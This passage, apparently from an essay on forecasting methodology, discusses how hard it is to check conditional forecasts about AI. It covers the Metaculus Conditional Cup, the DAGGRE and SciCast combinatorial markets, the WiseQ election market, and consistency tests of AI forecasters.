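McCaslin and colleagues also say they don't know whether people's conditional forecasts are accurate. The three AI pairs from Metaculus's Conditional Cup show why this is hard to find out. The three forecasts that were not annulled were 1%, 1% and 20%. Only the last outcome, frontier open-source AI, happened, so the Brier scores are 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.64. The average is 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, and almost all of it comes from one question.

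The Cup's 60 or so planned pairs would be too few to test forecasts about unlikely shocks. If each condition had a 10% chance, about six would occur. Suppose forecasters gave the outcome a 30% chance in each of those six cases, and that was the correct probability. The share of cases in which the outcome happened would still typically differ from 30% by about 19 percentage points through luck alone. Reducing that error to 5 points would require 84 conditions to occur, and therefore about 840 unrelated pairs.

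Baseball has enough games for a test of that size. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has tried conditional trees on baseball but doesn't seem to have published the results. Even a good score would be weak evidence that conditional forecasts about AI are accurate, because forecasters can look up how often a baseball team that leads halfway through a game goes on to win, but they have no record of past AI pauses to consult.

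Long horizons are a further difficulty. According to McCaslin and colleagues, most studies of forecasting accuracy cover questions that resolve within two years. They cite one study in which experts beat simple base rates over 25 years on at least some types of question, but were much less accurate than over shorter periods.

In September 2025, FRI reviewed some near-term AI forecasts from its 2022 existential risk tournament and found that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. This is only indirect evidence about conditional forecasts, since a person can be wrong about the pace of AI and right about the effects of a pause. In the earlier example, progress is fast with probability 40%. A forecaster who made that 10% would put the chance of AGI by 2035 in a world without pauses at 27% instead of 48%, even if their forecasts for each speed of progress were all correct.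 Someone who predicts AI test scores well may also not know how companies would respond to a ban.

### DAGGRE, SciCast and an election market

Two George Mason University projects, funded by the American intelligence research agency IARPA, let large numbers of people make conditional forecasts. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016) describes the first, DAGGRE, which covered world events and ran from September 2011 to May 2013. It had about 100 questions open at a time and about 300 users a month, and it paid them for taking part but not for accuracy. Its successor, SciCast, covered science and technology. According to *SciCast* (Laskey, Hanson and colleagues, 2015), it had more than 10,000 users and about 800 questions by early 2015, but users made only about 200 forecasts a day, or one per question every four days. Small payments for activity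 produced sharp bursts of forecasting, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect.

Both projects used combinatorial markets, in which a trader can change a single conditional probability. Laskey, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, explain how such a trade pays off. Suppose a trader raises the chance of AGI given war from 40% to 50%. The trader's points then change in proportion to one of these amounts:

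- War and AGI: ln(0.50 / 0.40) = +0.22
- War and no AGI: ln(0.50 / 0.60) = −0.18
- No war: 0

The trade leaves the chance of war and the peacetime forecast for AGI unchanged. Because the software derives every forecast from one probability distribution, nobody can commit the conjunction fallacy.

George Mason University's *SciCast Crowdsources Forecasts on Science and Technology Events and Innovations* (2014) reports that the method did 40% better than a simple average of forecasts in a two-year test on geopolitical questions, presumably DAGGRE's. That figure covers the whole market, and conditional trades may have contributed little to it, because DAGGRE already beat an average of forecasts by a wide margin in its first year, when it was an ordinary market without them. A separate score for the conditional forecasts on SciCast or DAGGRE is hard to find.

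*Improving Forecasting Accuracy Using Bayesian Network Decomposition in Prediction Markets* (Berea, Maxwell and Twardy, 2012) describes a DAGGRE case study on whether Greece would leave the European Union by 1 June 2012. Traders forecast this directly and also forecast related events, such as a German vote to expel Greece. The researchers put the related forecasts into a Bayesian network whose conditional probabilities they had chosen themselves, including a 90% chance that other members would follow Germany's vote.

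Greece stayed. From 29 March, when the related questions opened, the traders' direct forecast had a Brier score of 0.0025 and the network's had 0.00003, equivalent to steady forecasts of about 5% and 0.6% that Greece would leave. The network's forecast did better because it was more confident, and the site didn't allow traders to forecast below 1%. With the same limit, the network would have scored 0.0001. If Greece had left, the network would have had the worse score, so one question can't show that its confidence was justified.

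Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues scored far more forecasts in *A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections*. Their play-money market, WiseQ, ran for seven weeks before the November 2012 U.S. elections. In that time 437 people made 3,137 trades, and more than a third of them bet on combinations, such as one party winning both Ohio and Virginia. They scored the market's presidential forecasts for all 1,275 pairs of states, counting Washington, D.C., as a state.

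WiseQ beat two rules of thumb, both applied to single-state forecasts from PredictWise, a site that combined polls, betting markets and a statistical model. One rule treats the states as independent. The other ranks the states and assumes that a candidate who wins any state also wins every easier one. WiseQ's lead was larger than on individual presidential races, which suggests that it captured some of the connections between states.

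Scoring combinations avoids annulment, because one of the four possible results for each pair of states always happens. But it also mixes two skills, as the logarithmic score shows:

ln P(A and B) = ln P(B) + ln P(A | B)

A market's joint forecast for Ohio and Florida can therefore score well because its Ohio forecast is accurate, even if its estimate of how Florida's result depends on Ohio's is wrong. The 1,275 pairs also come from only 51 results on a single night, so they provide much less evidence than 1,275 separate tests would. The researchers could also build correlation between states into the opening prices, so the accuracy may not come entirely from the traders.

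WiseQ's conditional forecasts, like any other market's, can't be checked if the condition isn't met. On 4 October, it gave Mitt Romney a 41% chance of winning the presidency if he won Ohio. Barack Obama won Ohio, so we can't tell whether 41% was a good forecast.

### AI forecasters

AI could supply enough forecasts for a proper test. In *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), the language model GPT-6.1 Sol answered 1,590 probability questions for about $4. At that price, 840 pairs of forecasts would also cost about $4, although forecasts of real events need research, which costs extra.

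AI can also write and resolve the questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025 and later resolve them with about 95% accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts on these questions had a Brier score of 0.134, and GPT-5's had 0.149. Always answering 29%, the share of questions that resolved Yes, would have scored 0.21. The questions were not conditional, but a similar system could write conditional pairs whose conditions are settled within weeks.

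AI forecasters have caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that, as of October 2025, GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 on ForecastBench, FRI's test of AI forecasting, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. Dominus (2026) notes in *The Copier Line* that by July 2026 FRI was reporting that AI had reached parity. Dominus also calculates that, after correcting for the number of comparisons, none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had beaten the market prices supplied with some of the questions. An AI forecaster can do well on those questions by staying close to the price in an actively traded market, but there is no such market for a question about AGI under a pause.

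Tests of consistency have covered conditional questions more fully. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested models of that year against ten rules, including the law of total probability. Models that broke the rules less often were also more accurate on ordinary questions, and for some of the conditional rules the correlation was above 0.9. But making a model's answers more consistent on targeted rules didn't make them more accurate, or more consistent on the other rules. Consistency therefore seems to be more a symptom of good forecasting than a cause of it. The researchers also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which can then be used to test whether the correlation holds over longer periods.

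*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measured the guaranteed profit someone could make by betting against a model's forecasts. In one case, a model gave a 40.0% chance that a share price would fall slightly the next day, a 38.3% chance that it would rise slightly, and an 81.7% chance that it would do one or the other. The separate forecasts add up to only 78.3%, and a gambler could use the mismatch to make a guaranteed 1.1 cents per dollar staked. Average profits ranged from 0.2 cents for the most consistent of 15 models to 20 cents for the least. The more consistent models were usually more accurate too.

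Two of their results are discouraging for conditional forecasts. Models became less consistent when the questions linked two shares or several days, and a conditional forecast always links two events. Irrelevant details in a prompt could also increase inconsistency tenfold, and a carefully worded question about a compute cap contains many details, most with little bearing on when AGI will arrive.

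Potash tested newer models on the law of total probability. In one problem, a model reads several sources' track records and reports, and estimates the chance that a textile factory will close. In separate sessions, it estimates the chance that one of the sources is careful, and the chance of closure if that source is careful or careless. The correct answers fit together:

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

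GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed by only 1.5 percentage points from the average implied by its other answers, and Claude Opus 5.5's differed by 1.9. Some other models did much worse. GLM 5.3's answers varied with the wording, so asking several times and averaging would remove much of the inconsistency. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed inconsistent however Potash phrased the question. Longer reasoning didn't help.

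Inconsistency helped identify inaccurate answers. Within each model, the answers that conflicted most with its other answers had errors two to five times as large as those that were consistent. But replacing a direct answer with the implied average made it more accurate less than half the time. Bosse and colleagues had more success breaking questions into subquestions, which improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132, perhaps because it led to more research.

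Potash also tested whether models can distinguish an interventional probability from an ordinary conditional one. The problems gave counts of batteries that technicians had charged slowly or quickly, and named the production line as the only confounder. The models nearly always adjusted for it correctly. DeepSeek V4-Pro once answered 67% instead of 60.5%. It gave the success rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly, but the question was about imposing slow charging on a battery picked at random. GLM 5.3 made the same kind of mistake on the same problem. A question about a pause is much harder because nobody can supply the counts or a complete list of confounders.

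FutureSearch has its AI make both forecasts in a pair together so that they don't clash. This is convenient for users, but it hides the warning sign that Potash found, which appears only when the forecasts are requested separately. The company also advises users that two nearly identical forecasts mean the condition doesn't matter, but they could equally mean that the AI didn't think hard enough about the condition.

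None of these studies scored an AI's conditional forecasts of real events against what happened. The models' record on ordinary questions gives some reason to trust their forecasts for a world without a pause, which resembles the world they have data on, but less reason to trust their forecasts for a world with a pause.

### Asking the same people again in 2030

McCaslin and colleagues propose a follow-up survey for the 2030 indicators that would compare the original participants' new forecasts of extinction risk with the forecasts implied by their earlier answers.

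Under these predictions, the superforecaster who would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 10% after a mass lockout from bank accounts, elections or the internet should halve it to 0.05% if 2030 passes without one. If revenue from deep learning has kept doubling every two years, the superforecasters should multiply their forecasts by an average of 2.5, and the experts by an average of 1.2.

If people update roughly as they predicted, researchers will have better grounds for using value of information to choose questions, because the measure depends on forecasters knowing what would change their minds. If they don't, the result will be harder to interpret, because seven years of other AI news will have arrived since the main survey, and a forecaster who meant to halve their estimate might have doubled it for an unrelated reason. Researchers could partly allow for this by comparing indicators,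 since participants should be more likely to mention those with large predicted effects when explaining their new forecasts. Researchers should also collect the new forecasts before showing anyone the old ones, in case people stick to their earlier answers out of pride.

The test can't show whether the forecasts are right. A person could move from 0.1% to 10% exactly as predicted when the true risk was 1% all along. The test also can't show how anyone would have responded if the answer had been different, or whether an indicator causes the danger or is only a sign of it.

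With a tree about AGI by 2035, researchers could also compare the updated forecasts with the outcome five years later. But everyone's forecasts would be about the same event, so there would be only one outcome to score them against, however many people took part.
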